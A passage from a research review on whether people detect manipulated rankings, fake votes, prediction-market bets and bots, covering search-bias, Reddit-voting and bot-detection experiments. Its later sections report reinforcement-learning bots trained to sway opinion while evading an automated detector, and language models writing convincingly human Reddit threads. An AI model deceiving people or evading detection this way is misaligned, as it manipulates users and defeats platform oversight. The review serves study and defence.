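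Strictly, none of these figures is a detection rate for covert changes, because participants each saw one list, without an earlier version to compare it with, and could judge only whether it looked one-sided. An honest ranking might also look one-sided if most of the good pages on a subject favoured one view. The published awareness figures cover only people who saw biased lists. Without the share of people in the balanced groups who complained of bias, readers cannot work out a false alarm rate.

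### What a warning changes

Two further experiments in the 2017 study, also with 1,200 people each, tested whether a warning would help. In one, a banner with a caution symbol told participants that the results on the page favoured a particular candidate. In the other, they saw the banner and a label beside every result showing which candidate it supported.

| Warning | Showed awareness | Overall shift | Shift among aware people | Shift among everyone else |
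|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 39.0% | 67.9% | 36.8% |
| Banner | 21.5% | 22.1% | 16.7% | 23.6% |
| Banner and labels | 23.4% | 13.8% | 15.9% | 13.3% |

The researchers assigned people to the three versions at random, so the fall in the overall shift is good evidence that the warnings worked. The labels also led participants to spend more time on the 16th result, where the list switched from one candidate to the other, and to click on it more often.

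Even the detailed warning left about a third of the effect in place. Only alternating pages for Cameron with pages for Miliband removed the effect entirely. Alternation works only when a subject has two clear sides and someone has already classified the pages. Epstein and Li accept that an equal-time rule would generally make search results worthless, because people use a search engine to find the best pages first, but they suggest an exception for information about political candidates.

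The warnings relied on ratings that four people had given every page before the experiment began, so the researchers knew which way each list leaned and by how much. Users of a real search engine have no such ratings. Epstein and colleagues propose a browser extension that would estimate the bias of pages automatically, but even trained people find bias difficult to judge. The researchers cite work in which human coders identified biased language with less than 60% accuracy.

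The warning experiments also show a weakness in the measure of awareness. The researchers counted only 21.5% of participants in the biased groups as aware, even though a banner had told all of them that the results were biased. Some people may have ignored the banner. But the shift was also much smaller among people not counted as aware, at 23.6% with the banner and 13.3% with the labels, compared with 36.8% with no warning. Many of them must have read the warning and acted on it without later writing that bias had bothered them.

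The 8.1% is therefore a lower bound, as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge, and the true rate is unknown. The figure leaves out anyone who noticed the bias but was not bothered by it. It would also leave out someone who wrote "everything was about how great Cameron is" if none of those words was on the researchers' list.

### Noticing the bias did not protect people

In the experiment without a warning, people who noticed the bias moved towards the favoured candidate by 67.9%, compared with 36.8% for people who did not. The gap was smaller in the 2015 experiment, at 45.0% compared with 36.3%. Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust search engines so much that they take a one-sided list as confirmation that the favoured candidate is better. That conclusion would be reasonable for someone who believes that the best pages rank highest. In a 2012 Pew survey that the 2017 paper cites,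 66% of search engine users called search engines a fair and unbiased source of information.

The gap of 31 points in vote manipulation power exaggerates the difference between people who noticed the bias and the rest. The measure divides the gain in supporters by the number the favoured candidate started with, and that candidate started with a smaller share of the people who noticed. The published percentages and test results imply that about 65 people noticed the bias in 2017. Of these, 28 supported the favoured candidate before searching and 47 did afterwards, a rise of 29 percentage points. Among the other 735 or so, the number rose from about 364 to 498, or by 18 points.

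In the 2025 study, people who noticed the bias had shifted by 100% after using all three platforms, compared with 65.1% for the rest. But only 20 people noticed, and the percentages are consistent with a rise from eight supporters to 16 in that group.

The researchers did not randomly assign who would notice. In all three of the 2017 experiments, people who showed awareness were more likely to click on lower-ranked results, so they may have searched differently in other ways too. Someone who reads many pages closely has more chances both to see a pattern and to be persuaded. A change in opinion could also have made people more likely to report noticing. Participants voted again before answering the question about what bothered them, and a person whose opinion had just changed might find it easier to recall that the pages all favored one side.

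These comparisons therefore cannot show that noticing bias makes people more vulnerable, but they are evidence against the assumption that people who spot a biased ranking will discount it. A warning banner may work better because it tells people both that the results favour one candidate and that the reason is bias in the list. Someone who notices unaided that most results favour Cameron still has to decide whether Cameron is the stronger candidate or the list is unfair.

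The 2017 paper concludes that awareness reduced the effect when people were warned, but the evidence for this is thin. Among people who saw only the banner, those who showed awareness shifted somewhat less than the others, but the confidence intervals overlap (8.7–24.6% and 18.9–28.3%). Among people who also saw the labels, those who showed awareness shifted slightly more than the others.

### How closely the experiments resemble real searches

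Most of the participants were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for online tasks, so they had a reason to finish quickly. In the large 2015 experiment, they spent an average of about five minutes on the search engine, half as long as the people who came to the laboratory in San Diego, which gave them fewer chances to notice a pattern in the results.

The researchers also selected people who knew little about the subject. In the video experiments, they excluded anyone who rated their familiarity with either candidate above three out of ten. People who know little are the easiest to influence and have the least knowledge to check a list against. A committed supporter of one party would probably notice sooner that every prominent page attacked her candidate, and would also be harder to persuade.

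The mock search engine fixed the query for the 2017 participants, but real searchers can change theirs. Someone who doubts the results for an election can search for the other candidate by name or try another search engine. On the other hand, the experimental bias was extreme, with half the list favouring one side and the other half its rival. An operator who wanted to avoid attention could make much smaller changes, and the findings with masks suggest that fewer people would notice them.

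The experiments measured votes minutes after the search. Neither Epstein and Li nor the 2025 study tested whether the changes in opinion lasted. Epstein and Li argue that repeated exposure might strengthen the effect, which is possible, but in a real campaign people also hear from the other side.

Epstein led all the experiments in the table, and he argues publicly for permanent monitoring of search companies. The 2017 replication had three co-authors at Northeastern University, and its data and code are public, so its figures are easier to check.

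### Whether people respond to position or to what they read

In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) examined why a biased ranking changes opinions. People might give more weight to pages near the top (an order effect), or they might adopt whichever view is most common among the pages they open (an exposure effect). The earlier experiments could not separate the two, because their first page of results favoured one side and most people read little beyond it.

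Draws and colleagues gave 364 people a page of ten results on a disputed question, such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. Every page had five results supporting the claim and five opposing it. The least biased version mixed the two sides, and the most biased version put all five results from one side first. Participants started with mild opinions and had to spend at least two minutes with the results. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which left them less room to choose a favourable analysis later.

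About 70% of participants changed their opinion by at least one point on a seven-point scale, but the size of the change did not differ significantly between the rankings. In a Bayesian analysis, the results were 8.6 times as likely if the ranking had no effect as if it had one. Draws and colleagues conclude that order effects probably do not drive opinion change.

The apparent conflict with Epstein's experiments may arise because the main test ignored the direction of change. Moving one point towards the side at the top of the list counted the same as moving one point away from it. Draws and colleagues adopted this measure after registering the study, because some lists favoured supporters and others opponents, so changes in opposite directions might have cancelled out.

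Their exploratory analysis, which separates the two directions, gives a different impression. With the least biased ranking, people whose list favoured the claim ended up 0.02 points more supportive than people whose list opposed it. The gap was 0.17 points with moderate bias and 0.67 with extreme bias. The last gap would be statistically significant by itself (*p* = 0.01), but the researchers had not planned the test.

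Much of this seems to depend on which pages people opened. In the extreme version, supporting pages made up 74% of the results people clicked on when those pages came first, and 32% when they came last. The larger the share of supporting pages among a person's clicks, the more supportive that person became. Among the 77 participants who read equal numbers from both sides, the order made no detectable difference. An altered ranking may therefore work mainly by changing which pages people read, and someone who opens three pages that agree has still read three genuine sources.

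Draws and colleagues also asked people how diverse the viewpoints in the results had been. The answers did not vary with the ranking, so the researchers infer that people did not perceive the bias. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because every list contained the same balance of views. A participant who saw five supporting pages followed by five opposing ones could have noticed the order and still correctly rated the list as diverse.

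### Booking.com scores that guests could check

Hotel guests once noticed a distorted score because they knew what ratings they had given. Booking.com asked guests to rate a hotel in several categories and combined the answers into a score out of ten. According to InsideHook's *Does this travel website inflate its lowest ratings*, a Reddit user chose the unhappiest face in every category and got a score of 2.5.

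A minimum of 2.5 raises bad scores more than good ones. If the scale ran evenly from 2.5 to ten, a hotel that deserved a four on a scale starting at zero would receive 5.5, an increase of more than a third, while one that deserved a nine would receive 9.25. The order of hotels on the site would stay the same, so nobody could detect the distortion from the ranking. The scores would still mislead people about how good a hotel was, especially if they compared its score with one from another site.

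*Be Careful; Things Can Be Worse than They Appear* (Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2017) compared the ratings of 803 hotels on three platforms. One platform's ratings were up to 37% higher, with the largest differences among low-to-medium quality hotels. *Effects of the Booking.com scoring system* (Mellinas, Martínez María-Dolores and Bernal García, 2016) had found a similar pattern by comparing Booking.com with Priceline, which used a conventional scale. Both studies used ratings from another site as the reference.

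Eslami and colleagues also studied the hotel reviews of 162 users who had discovered the bias themselves. These users warned others about the scoring system in their reviews. Some tried to work out how the algorithm calculated the total, and some tried to correct their own scores.

The 2017 search study quotes an awareness rate of 8.1% from this research and notes that its own rate was the same. The match is probably a coincidence. Both studies looked for keywords in what people wrote, but the search participants were answering a question, while the hotel guests raised the matter unprompted in public reviews.

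A guest who found the problem could also prove it, because anyone could open the same form, choose the lowest marks and see the result. A voter with a misprinted ballot cannot prove the misprint. A distortion that few people notice can still be exposed if one of them can publish the discovery and others can repeat it.

In January 2025, Booking.com replaced its plain average of three years of reviews with a weighted score that favours recent ones, according to *The weight of a review* (2025). The new score may be more useful to travellers, but they can no longer check it by taking a simple average, and shoppers can't check Amazon's star ratings that way either.

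The order of reviews can also mislead. *What went wrong with Booking.com*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, describes a holiday let in Montenegro with a score of 6.4. The reviews that the site displayed first, as "most relevant", gave it nine and seven out of ten. When Which? sorted the reviews by date, ten of the latest 12 were furious, and some called the property a scam. Booking.com responded that customers could always change the order. This lets readers compare two orderings of the same items, which search engines rarely allow, but it helps only those who think to do it.

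### Feeds that people may not know are ranked

People cannot suspect that someone has altered a ranking if they do not know it exists. Epstein and colleagues (2017), summarising earlier user studies, report that most Facebook users seemed entirely unaware that an algorithm ordered their news feed. If a friend's posts disappeared from the feed, such a user might conclude that the friend had stopped posting. Those studies were small and are now old, and many more people have since heard of "the algorithm". They still could not tell from that alone when the algorithm had changed.

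For a week in January 2012, Facebook researchers reduced the number of emotional posts in the feeds of about 690,000 people to see whether this would affect the emotions in their own posts. It had a slight effect. The researchers used software to count emotional words and did not ask anyone whether they had noticed a change. The experiment became widely known only when they published it in 2014.

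More recent experiments have used volunteers. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, moving hostile partisan posts up or down. This changed how warmly people felt towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Participants had installed a browser extension for the study, so they had reason to expect something unusual in their feeds. Asking them whether they had noticed a change would not measure how often ordinary users notice one that a platform makes without warning.

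## When false votes are added to a tally

A program can change a ranking by voting through ordinary accounts, because the site counts its votes along with everyone else's. It does not need access to the operator's systems.

A few false votes matter most when they come early. Suppose a new post has ten votes from real readers and a program adds ten more. If the higher score moves the post up the page, more people see it, and some vote for it because they like it or because others seem to. By the time the total reaches 2,000, the program's share has fallen from half to 0.5%. An investigator who checked every account would find 1,990 real people, many of whom might never have seen the post without the program's votes. The false votes are easiest to notice while few people have seen the post, but hardly anyone has a reason to check it then.

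Researchers have tested this process by adding false votes themselves. Their experiments give good evidence of how people respond to a false signal, but hardly any of whether they notice it.

### One false vote on a comment

Muchnik and colleagues ran their experiment on a news site similar to Reddit, which they cannot name for legal reasons. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. The researchers added one upvote to 4,049 new comments and one downvote to 1,942, and left the rest alone for comparison.

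The first person to view a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up than the first viewer of an untreated comment. This advantage accumulated, producing the 25% increase in final ratings. According to a passage from the paper quoted in the forum post *Meta*, these comments did not receive significantly more or fewer down-votes than the others.

People responded differently to false down-votes. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* reports that comments that started at minus one drew more down-votes than untreated comments but also more up-votes, and that their final ratings were not significantly different from those of untreated comments. Taylor, who co-wrote the study, says in the blog post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that some people corrected the negative rating while others followed it, and the two responses cancelled out. They cancelled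 out only on average, so the false vote may still have left some comments with much lower scores and others with higher ones.

False up-votes and false down-votes both increased voting. Taylor and his co-authors found little evidence that the false votes simply attracted different people, such as users who vote everything up. The proportion of up-votes changed within the same groups of users, so they conclude that the false votes altered opinions as well as turnout.

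The experiment recorded votes but did not measure whether readers noticed the false ones. Readers "corrected" the false down-votes only by offsetting them with their own votes. Someone who sees a sensible comment at minus one may vote it up because the score seems unfair, and would do the same if a real person had cast the down-vote. Readers also had nothing suspicious to notice, because one early vote in either direction is normal on such a site.

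### Different results on Reddit

Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger used the same method on Reddit for *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program picked a new post every two minutes and randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or did nothing. A second program did the same with comments. They recorded each score four days later and subtracted their own vote.

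| | News site comments (Muchnik and colleagues) | Reddit posts | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the experiment | 101,281 | 93,019 | 96,486 |
| Average effect of one false up-vote | +25% | +11% | No significant effect |
| Average effect of one false down-vote | No significant effect | −5% | −37% |

An 11% increase would take a post from 500 points to 555, with all the extra points coming from real users. But 11% is an average, and the effect was very uneven. Most posts ended with two points or fewer whatever the program did, and the false votes made the most difference among posts that became popular. A post with a false up-vote was about 25% more likely to reach 2,000 points than one with no false vote.

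The two experiments had different results for down-votes, probably because the sites displayed comments differently. The news site listed comments by time, so a comment at minus one stayed visible and people could vote it back up. Reddit ranks comments by votes and shows only the top 200 by default. In a long discussion, one early down-vote could push a comment out of sight before anyone could counter the vote. Glenski and Weninger consider this the likely reason for the 37% fall, but they could not test it because they did not record where each comment appeared.

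They did not measure whether users noticed the votes either, but they cite a survey in which Reddit users said other people's votes had little effect on their own. The experiments contradict that belief, and people who hold it have little reason to worry whether early votes are real.

Reddit does not seem to have intervened. The programs cast about 129,000 votes over five months, and the researchers checked periodically that Reddit had not blocked their accounts or ignored their votes. The votes went to randomly chosen posts and comments, whereas people who buy or trade votes usually concentrate on particular content, so Reddit's defences may have been designed to detect a different pattern. Reddit might have silently discarded some votes, but it can't have discarded all of them, because they changed the results.

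### The inverted song chart

A much larger change should be easier to notice. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, reversed an entire popularity chart. Their 12,207 participants visited an online music market where they could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The market listed 48 songs in order of downloads, with the count beside each one.

After a period of honest counting, the researchers swapped the counts in two copies of the market. The most popular song took the count and position of the least popular, the second took those of the 47th, and so on. From then on, the site added real downloads to the false starting counts.

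Most songs that the researchers had moved up attracted more downloads, and most that they had moved down attracted fewer, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. The song that had been most popular before the swap started at the bottom of a list that people had to scroll through. Among the second half of participants, it received 75 downloads in one copy of the market and 99 in the other, compared with 74 and 58 for the song that had taken its place.

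Salganik and Watts also found that people downloaded fewer songs overall after the inversion. Nobody said the chart seemed wrong, and the drop has a simpler explanation than unspoken suspicion. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, analysed data from an earlier experiment of this kind and found that popularity affected which songs people tried, but not whether they then downloaded them. Someone using the inverted chart would therefore try the songs at the top, find them mediocre and download fewer, and could still believe that the chart was genuine and her own taste unusual.

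Some participants may have distrusted the chart and left, but download counts don't separate them from people who were merely disappointed. The result is evidence that the false chart served people worse, but whether anyone noticed can only be inferred from their behaviour.

An operator sees the download totals, so the fall could still help it detect false votes. The researchers could recognise the fall because they could compare the market with unaltered copies. A real music service has only one market, and if sales dropped, its managers might blame a weak month for new releases.

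### Why a false lead often shrinks

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that the best songs normally recover. He defines the better of two options as the one most people would choose if they could not see anyone else's choice. A false lead for the worse option can last only if the next person's probability of choosing it is at least its share of the choices so far. If 90% of earlier people appear to have chosen it and the next person has a 70% chance of choosing it, its share will fall.

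In his example, only 15% of people would choose option A on their own, but 95% of the early choices happen to be for A. If later people compromise halfway between their own preferences and the crowd's, they will choose A 55% of the time. Once there are as many later choices as early ones, A's overall share will have fallen to 75%. The next people will see weaker support for A and choose it even less often.

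A little algebra shows how general this is. Let *q* be the share of people who would choose A independently and *s* the share displayed. If people give the displayed share a weight of *w*, between zero and one, the next person chooses A with probability:

*ws* + (1 − *w*)*q*

When *w* is below one, this equals *s* only if *s* equals *q*, so the displayed share drifts back towards the honest one. The speed depends heavily on *w*. If the display updates after every vote, the gap between *s* and *q* shrinks in proportion to *N*^−(1 − *w*), where *N* is the total number of votes. Halving the gap takes a fourfold increase in total votes when *w* is one half. It takes about a thousandfold increase when *w* is 0.9, and most polls would close long before that.

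Van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier sets of experiments and found that people consistently followed the crowd too weakly to sustain a false lead. The oldest were Solomon Asch's conformity experiments from the 1950s, in which actors in effect cast false votes aloud by all giving the same plainly wrong answer about the length of a line. Participants repeated the wrong answer 37% of the time, but only 9% of the time when one other person had given the right one. In the song experiment, the better song narrowed the gap in every pair where the swap had favoured the worse one, although the experiment ended before all the better songs had caught up.

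He then ran a longer experiment with 5,068 people recruited online. They made seven choices between two options, such as two pieces of modern art or two film stars running for president. Among people who saw no vote counts, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option. Most of the others saw counts that started with 100 to 138 false votes for that option and seven to nine for its rival, giving the less popular option about 93% of the starting votes.

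The first 100 people to see these counts chose the option favoured by the false votes about half the time. Later groups chose it less often, and in all seven cases the other option eventually took the lead. Over the whole experiment, people who saw the counts chose the falsely favoured option between 34% and 43% of the time, only slightly more often than people who saw no counts. By the end, the false votes made up 3–4% of each total.

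This is strong evidence that a large crowd can overcome a false lead, at least when the two options remain equally easy to choose, but the correction takes time. If an option has a false lead of 110 votes and 60% of later voters choose its rival, the lead shrinks by 20 with every 100 votes cast, so the rival catches up after about 550 votes. If the poll closed sooner, the wrong option would win. Van de Rijt accepts that someone who can manipulate the counts may still profit from a temporary change.

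Later voters can also correct the result only if there is a better option for them to return to. In the earlier example, an agent adds 30 false votes to one side of a poll tied at 500 votes each. If later voters split evenly, that side will keep its 30-vote lead and win, even though its share will fall towards 50% as the poll grows.

The argument concerns only which option comes first, so it also does not rule out the lasting increases that Muchnik and colleagues found. Social influence may exaggerate the difference between two items without reversing their order, so a good comment with a false up-vote could end up with a misleadingly high score.

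### When the crowd cannot see the alternative

The correction can fail if popularity decides what people see. Van de Rijt tested this with another 550 people, using the same false starting counts. Each person saw only the options that two randomly chosen earlier participants had picked. If both had picked the same one, the software recorded that choice automatically, and the person could not choose the other.

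Under this rule, the worse option kept its lead in two of the seven cases, the election and a choice between environmental proposals. It received 54% and 55% of the choices, compared with 40% and 31% among people who saw no counts. The longer it led, the fewer people had the chance to choose its rival.

Many platforms fall between these two conditions. The song market listed every song, so a determined listener could scroll to the bottom, find a good one and help it recover. Reddit hides most comments in a long discussion, and a trending list shows what is already popular. The effects of false votes are likely to last longest where the votes push rivals out of view, because the people who would have preferred those rivals never learn of them.

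### Correction is different from detection

A crowd corrects for false votes when later choices move the result back towards what it would have been without them, and detects them when someone concludes that they are false. People in van de Rijt's experiment could correct the counts without suspecting anything, just by choosing the picture they liked even though most earlier people seemed to prefer the other one.

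Correcting a tally without identifying the false votes gives the public much less protection. The operator cannot remove the accounts responsible, so their owner can use them again, and nobody warns the people who acted on the false result in the meantime. Readers who vote up any comment that seems underrated will also cancel a real person's considered down-vote along with a program's random one.

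People who notice that scores have been distorted cannot always correct them. The hotel guests who discovered that Booking.com's lowest possible score was 2.5 could warn others, but they could not restore the true scores.

The voting experiments could not have shown whether users can tell false votes from real ones, even with more participants, because the two looked identical on the screen. The experiments also recorded only what people chose, whereas researchers who study misprinted ballots ask people what they noticed and count complaints.

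### False bets in prediction markets

One might expect prediction markets to resist manipulation better than votes, because people can profit by correcting a wrong price. In these markets, people bet on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. A "yes" share pays one unit if the event happens, so a price of 0.60 implies a 60% chance.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet with a currency called mana. They bought enough "yes" shares in a randomly chosen third of the markets to raise the price by five percentage points, bought enough "no" shares in another third to lower it by five points, and left the rest alone. The bets were not based on any information about the events.

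On Manifold, software sets the price. In the simplest version, it holds *y* "yes" shares and *n* "no" shares, quotes a price of *n*/(*n* + *y*), and keeps the product of *y* and *n* constant after each trade. If it starts with 1,000 of each, the price is 50%. A person who spends about 106 units on "yes" shares leaves the software with about 1,106 "no" shares and 904 "yes" shares, which raises the price to 55%. The researchers excluded markets that would have cost more than 200 mana to move by five points, so no manipulation cost more than about two dollars at the exchange rate of the time.

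The bets opened a ten-point gap between the markets they pushed up and those they pushed down. After a week, other traders had undone a quarter of the change, leaving a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 6.9 points after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. An earlier experiment by the economist Colin Camerer found that the effect of random bets on horse races vanished within about 20 minutes. But he cancelled his bets before the races began, and the bettors may have had a better shared sense of what the odds should be.

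Rasooly and Rozzi explain the slow recovery with a model in which traders form a new belief from the price *p* and their original belief *π*:

new belief = *λp* + (1 − *λ*)*π*

The weight *λ* plays the same role as *w* in the voting example. If *λ* is one, traders believe whatever the price implies, and the manipulation never fades. But in a market, the price may not recover fully even when *λ* is zero, because each trader has limited money and dislikes risk. In a simulation, 11 traders who ignored the price when forming their beliefs reversed only about 40% of the manipulated price change.

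The effect of the false bets faded faster where traders could consult independent evidence. About 9% of the markets were on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site. In those markets, 47% of the change disappeared within a week, compared with 23% in the others. The Metaculus forecast gave traders something like a reference record, though it was another estimate that could be wrong. Prices also recovered faster in markets with more traders (33%, compared with 17% in those with fewer). Both differences narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers did not assign these characteristics at random, so busy markets may recover faster for some other reason.

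The study did not measure whether traders noticed the manipulation. They could see each market's price history, including the sudden jump, but nothing in it showed that the buyer had no information. A trader who thought 55% was too high would bet against it whether she suspected manipulation or disagreed. Some corrections may have involved no human judgement, since automated programs that look for mispriced markets do much of the trading on Manifold.

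After a draft of the first study had begun to circulate, the researchers ran a second experiment in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. They worried that people might notice a series of identical five-point jumps, so they changed the size of their bets from five points to four. The results were similar. The gap narrowed but was still present on each of the six days for which they had complete data.

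The markets were small, with an average of 27 traders in the main experiment. Moving the price in a market worth millions of dollars would cost far more, but according to the model, the change might also last longer, since other traders would need more money to reverse it and might assume that such a large bet came from someone well informed. Nobody has tested this in markets that large. Rasooly and Rozzi think their single bets understate the danger, because a real manipulator could bet repeatedly and vary the amounts.

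### Awards from bots on Reddit

Small artificial signals do not always change behaviour. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users awards, which appear as badges below a post or comment. They tested whether an award would encourage the recipient to contribute more, and whether it mattered if a bot had sent it.

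The experiment included 2,442 relatively inexperienced users between April 2025 and January 2026. Some received an award from an account that looked like an ordinary person's, and others from an account whose introduction read "I'm a bot, beep boop". The award message either praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the post had won a lottery. A control group received nothing.

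None of the awards increased the number or length of the recipients' contributions over the next 12 hours. Users who won the bot's lottery wrote less than the control group. But the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for the chance of a false positive, so this is weak evidence that winning the lottery made users write less.

This experiment gives some support to Oda and colleagues' inference that users noticed who had sent the award and why. Recipients were more likely to reply privately to the apparent person than to the bot, and those who heard from the apparent person replied less often to the lottery message than to praise for their logic or morals. But only the people who replied clearly showed that they had read the message. The sender had also announced itself, so the experiment did not test whether anyone could detect a hidden one.

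The lack of an effect on activity does not contradict the experiments with false votes. An award does not raise a post's score, and other users could see the badge but not who had given it or why. Oda and colleagues also measured how much the recipient wrote afterwards, whereas Muchnik and colleagues measured how other people rated the same comment. An earlier Reddit experiment with larger groups did find that anonymous awards encouraged people to contribute. Reddit has since redesigned its awards, which may have made them less meaningful. Oda and colleagues also acknowledge that their nine groups of about 270 people may have been too small to reveal a weak effect.

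Reddit itself noticed part of the experiment. Six months after the awards began, it "shadow-banned" two of the accounts posing as ordinary people, hiding their activity from other users without telling the account holders. The researchers' other accounts continued to work normally.

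## Whether people can tell automated accounts from human ones

Someone who cannot tell a false vote from a real one might still recognise the account behind it as automated. If 30 of the votes in a poll came from accounts that all joined last week and write in the same stilted style, a suspicious reader could infer that the total is false without a reference record to check it against.

People who try to spot automated accounts look at an account's profile and at the language, timing and opinions of its posts. They may become suspicious if they see an unrealistic photograph, a repeated phrase, hundreds of posts a day or constant support for one cause.

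An account that only votes gives readers almost nothing to judge it by. Reddit displays a post's score but not who voted, so readers have no accounts to inspect. Where a site does list who liked or followed something, an account's profile may be almost empty, but so are the profiles of many real people who read without posting. The site's operator has more evidence, including sign-in records. Almost all research on spotting bots uses accounts that post, so its detection rates are probably higher than anyone would achieve with accounts that only vote.

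### What users think a bot is

In *I Have No Idea What a Social Bot Is*, Kats and Sharif (2022) asked 297 social media users to define a bot. They advertised the study as a survey about social networks to avoid attracting people with a special interest in bots. Half the participants mentioned automation. Another 18% spoke vaguely of "something" that performs tasks, and 6% confused bots with other technology, such as the cookies websites use to track visitors. When asked what bots were for, 42% said they inflated the popularity of accounts or posts, so these participants already knew that popularity figures can be false.

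Participants then judged 20 Twitter accounts, half of them bots, from screenshots of the profile and a few recent posts. They classified 68.3% correctly on average, and nobody got all 20 right. They recognized about 60% of the bots and mistook 23% of the human accounts for bots.

At these rates, most of the accounts that people flagged as bots on a real platform would be human. Kats and Sharif cite an estimate that 9–15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. If 100 of 1,000 accounts were bots, the participants would flag 60 of the bots and about 209 human accounts, so more than three-quarters of the flagged accounts would be human.

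Participants had the most trouble judging fake followers, bots that inflate follower counts. These were the accounts in the study most similar to ones that only vote. The study's statistical model estimates that an 18-year-old without a degree who does not use Reddit heavily has a 76% chance of correctly judging an organisation's account. The same person has about a 37% chance of correctly judging a fake follower, lower than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

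Halfway through the task, the researchers showed everyone a short definition of bots. The definition seemed to help with political bots, but accuracy on the other accounts fell slightly, perhaps because people were getting tired. Heavy Twitter users did no better than anyone else. While 63% of participants thought that bots influenced other people, 53% thought that bots probably or definitely did not influence them, some because they believed they could spot them.

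### Eighty bots that adapted

The bots in that study could not respond to the people judging them, but *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) examined bots that changed their behaviour to avoid detection. The data come from a five-day experiment on DartPost, an imitation social network built for research. The experimenters recruited 225 people through Mechanical Turk, but only 86 took an active part, 32 of them every day.

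Eighty bots promoted four messages, including support for a wealth tax and the safety of genetically modified food. The programs that controlled them had learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to gain followers and shift opinion while avoiding an automatic detector that suspended suspicious accounts. Each of the four programs started with five active bots and kept 15 in reserve to replace any that were suspended. Bots could post, like, follow or stay inactive.

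After each day's session, participants listed the accounts they suspected. They could earn bonuses for accuracy, but nobody told them whether their reports were right.

La Gatta and colleagues score these reports with three measures. Precision is the share of reported accounts that really are bots. Recall is the share of bots that get reported, which is the same as the detection rate. The F1 score combines the two:

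F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 20 out of 100 accounts are bots, and someone reports ten accounts, six of which are bots. Their precision is 0.6, their recall is 0.3 and their F1 is 0.4. Someone who reported all 100 accounts without judging any of them would have a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33, so a reasonable F1 score does not always reflect good judgement.

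If a single report was enough to label an account a bot, the participants as a group had a precision of 0.575, a recall of 0.525 and an F1 of 0.549. They missed 38 of the 80 bots. Giving more weight to reports from more accurate participants raised precision to 0.672 and F1 to 0.582. But the researchers could calculate those weights only because they knew which accounts were bots. A platform would first have to check a sample of each user's reports to estimate their accuracy.

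Participants also reported many real people. Of the 77 accounts reported at least once, 35 were human. That is 16% of the 225 human accounts, but most of the 225 belonged to people who hardly used the site. If all 35 belonged to the 86 active participants, about two in five active participants were reported.

Accounts with several reports were more likely to be bots than accounts with only one. Of the accounts with one report, 47% were bots, compared with six of the seven accounts with four reports.

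All five reports that participants made on the first day were wrong, and their performance stayed level from the second day on. They received no feedback, so anyone with a mistaken idea of what a bot looks like had no way to correct it. Participants who liked and followed bots more often were better at detecting them, perhaps because they had seen more of the bots' posts. Participants also did better if bots had liked their posts, but being followed by bots made no difference. La Gatta and colleagues suggest that each like produced a notification, which prompted people to look at the bot's profile. Anonymous votes do not prompt people to check the voter's profile.

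The sample was small and unusual, since 84% of the recruits were men and 97% had a bachelor's or master's degree. Some of the most striking results come from very few people. The 14 participants without a master's degree had an F1 of 0.542, compared with 0.068 for the 72 who had one. La Gatta and colleagues speculate that educated people looked for outdated signs of automation, but the figures are doubtful because they imply an average of about 0.15 across all 86 people, whereas the scores for men and women imply about 0.45.

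### Adding software to human reports

La Gatta and colleagues also tested AI detectors that other researchers had trained on older collections of bots. The highest F1, 0.678, came from a detector that labelled every account a bot. Its precision of 0.513 indicates that about half the accounts in the comparison were bots, compared with only 26% of accounts on the site. If 26% of the accounts tested had been bots, its F1 would have been about 0.42. A more discriminating detector scored 0.582, the same as the weighted human reports.

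People and detectors agreed on about half of the accounts, little more than chance would produce. Each caught bots that the other missed, which is a good reason to combine them.

Before doing so, the researchers retrained the detectors on part of the experiment's own data, which raised the best single detector's F1 to 0.749. These are the results for the most precise combinations:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
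|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted human reports | 0.672 | 0.513 | 0.582 |
| Retrained detectors combined | 0.831 | 0.675 | 0.745 |
| Retrained detectors plus human reports | 0.871 | 0.675 | 0.761 |

Adding human reports made the combined detectors slightly more precise but did not help them find more bots. The paper gives a higher F1 of 0.801 for another way of combining them, but F1 can't exceed the average of precision and recall, and that method's precision (0.741) and recall (0.746) give an F1 of only 0.743.

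Retraining detectors on a list of known bots helped far more than adding human reports did, but a platform facing a new campaign would not have such a list. Human reports may be more useful as a substitute for it. Retraining detectors each day on accounts that participants had reported raised F1 by up to 20%, though on some days F1 fell.

### Language models in group discussions

The DartPost bots had learned when to post and whom to follow. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also hold a conversation, and they avoid many of the clumsy phrases that once gave bots away.

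Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions, one real and one in which a language model had written every comment. Participants picked the real one 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were right more often when the model was OpenAI's GPT-4o (66%) than when it was Meta's Llama 3 70B (56%). Longer discussions did not reliably improve their accuracy.

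Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones are now available. More capable models are not necessarily harder to spot. GPT-4o was the more capable of the two but was easier to spot, which Bouleimen and colleagues suggest was because of its polish.

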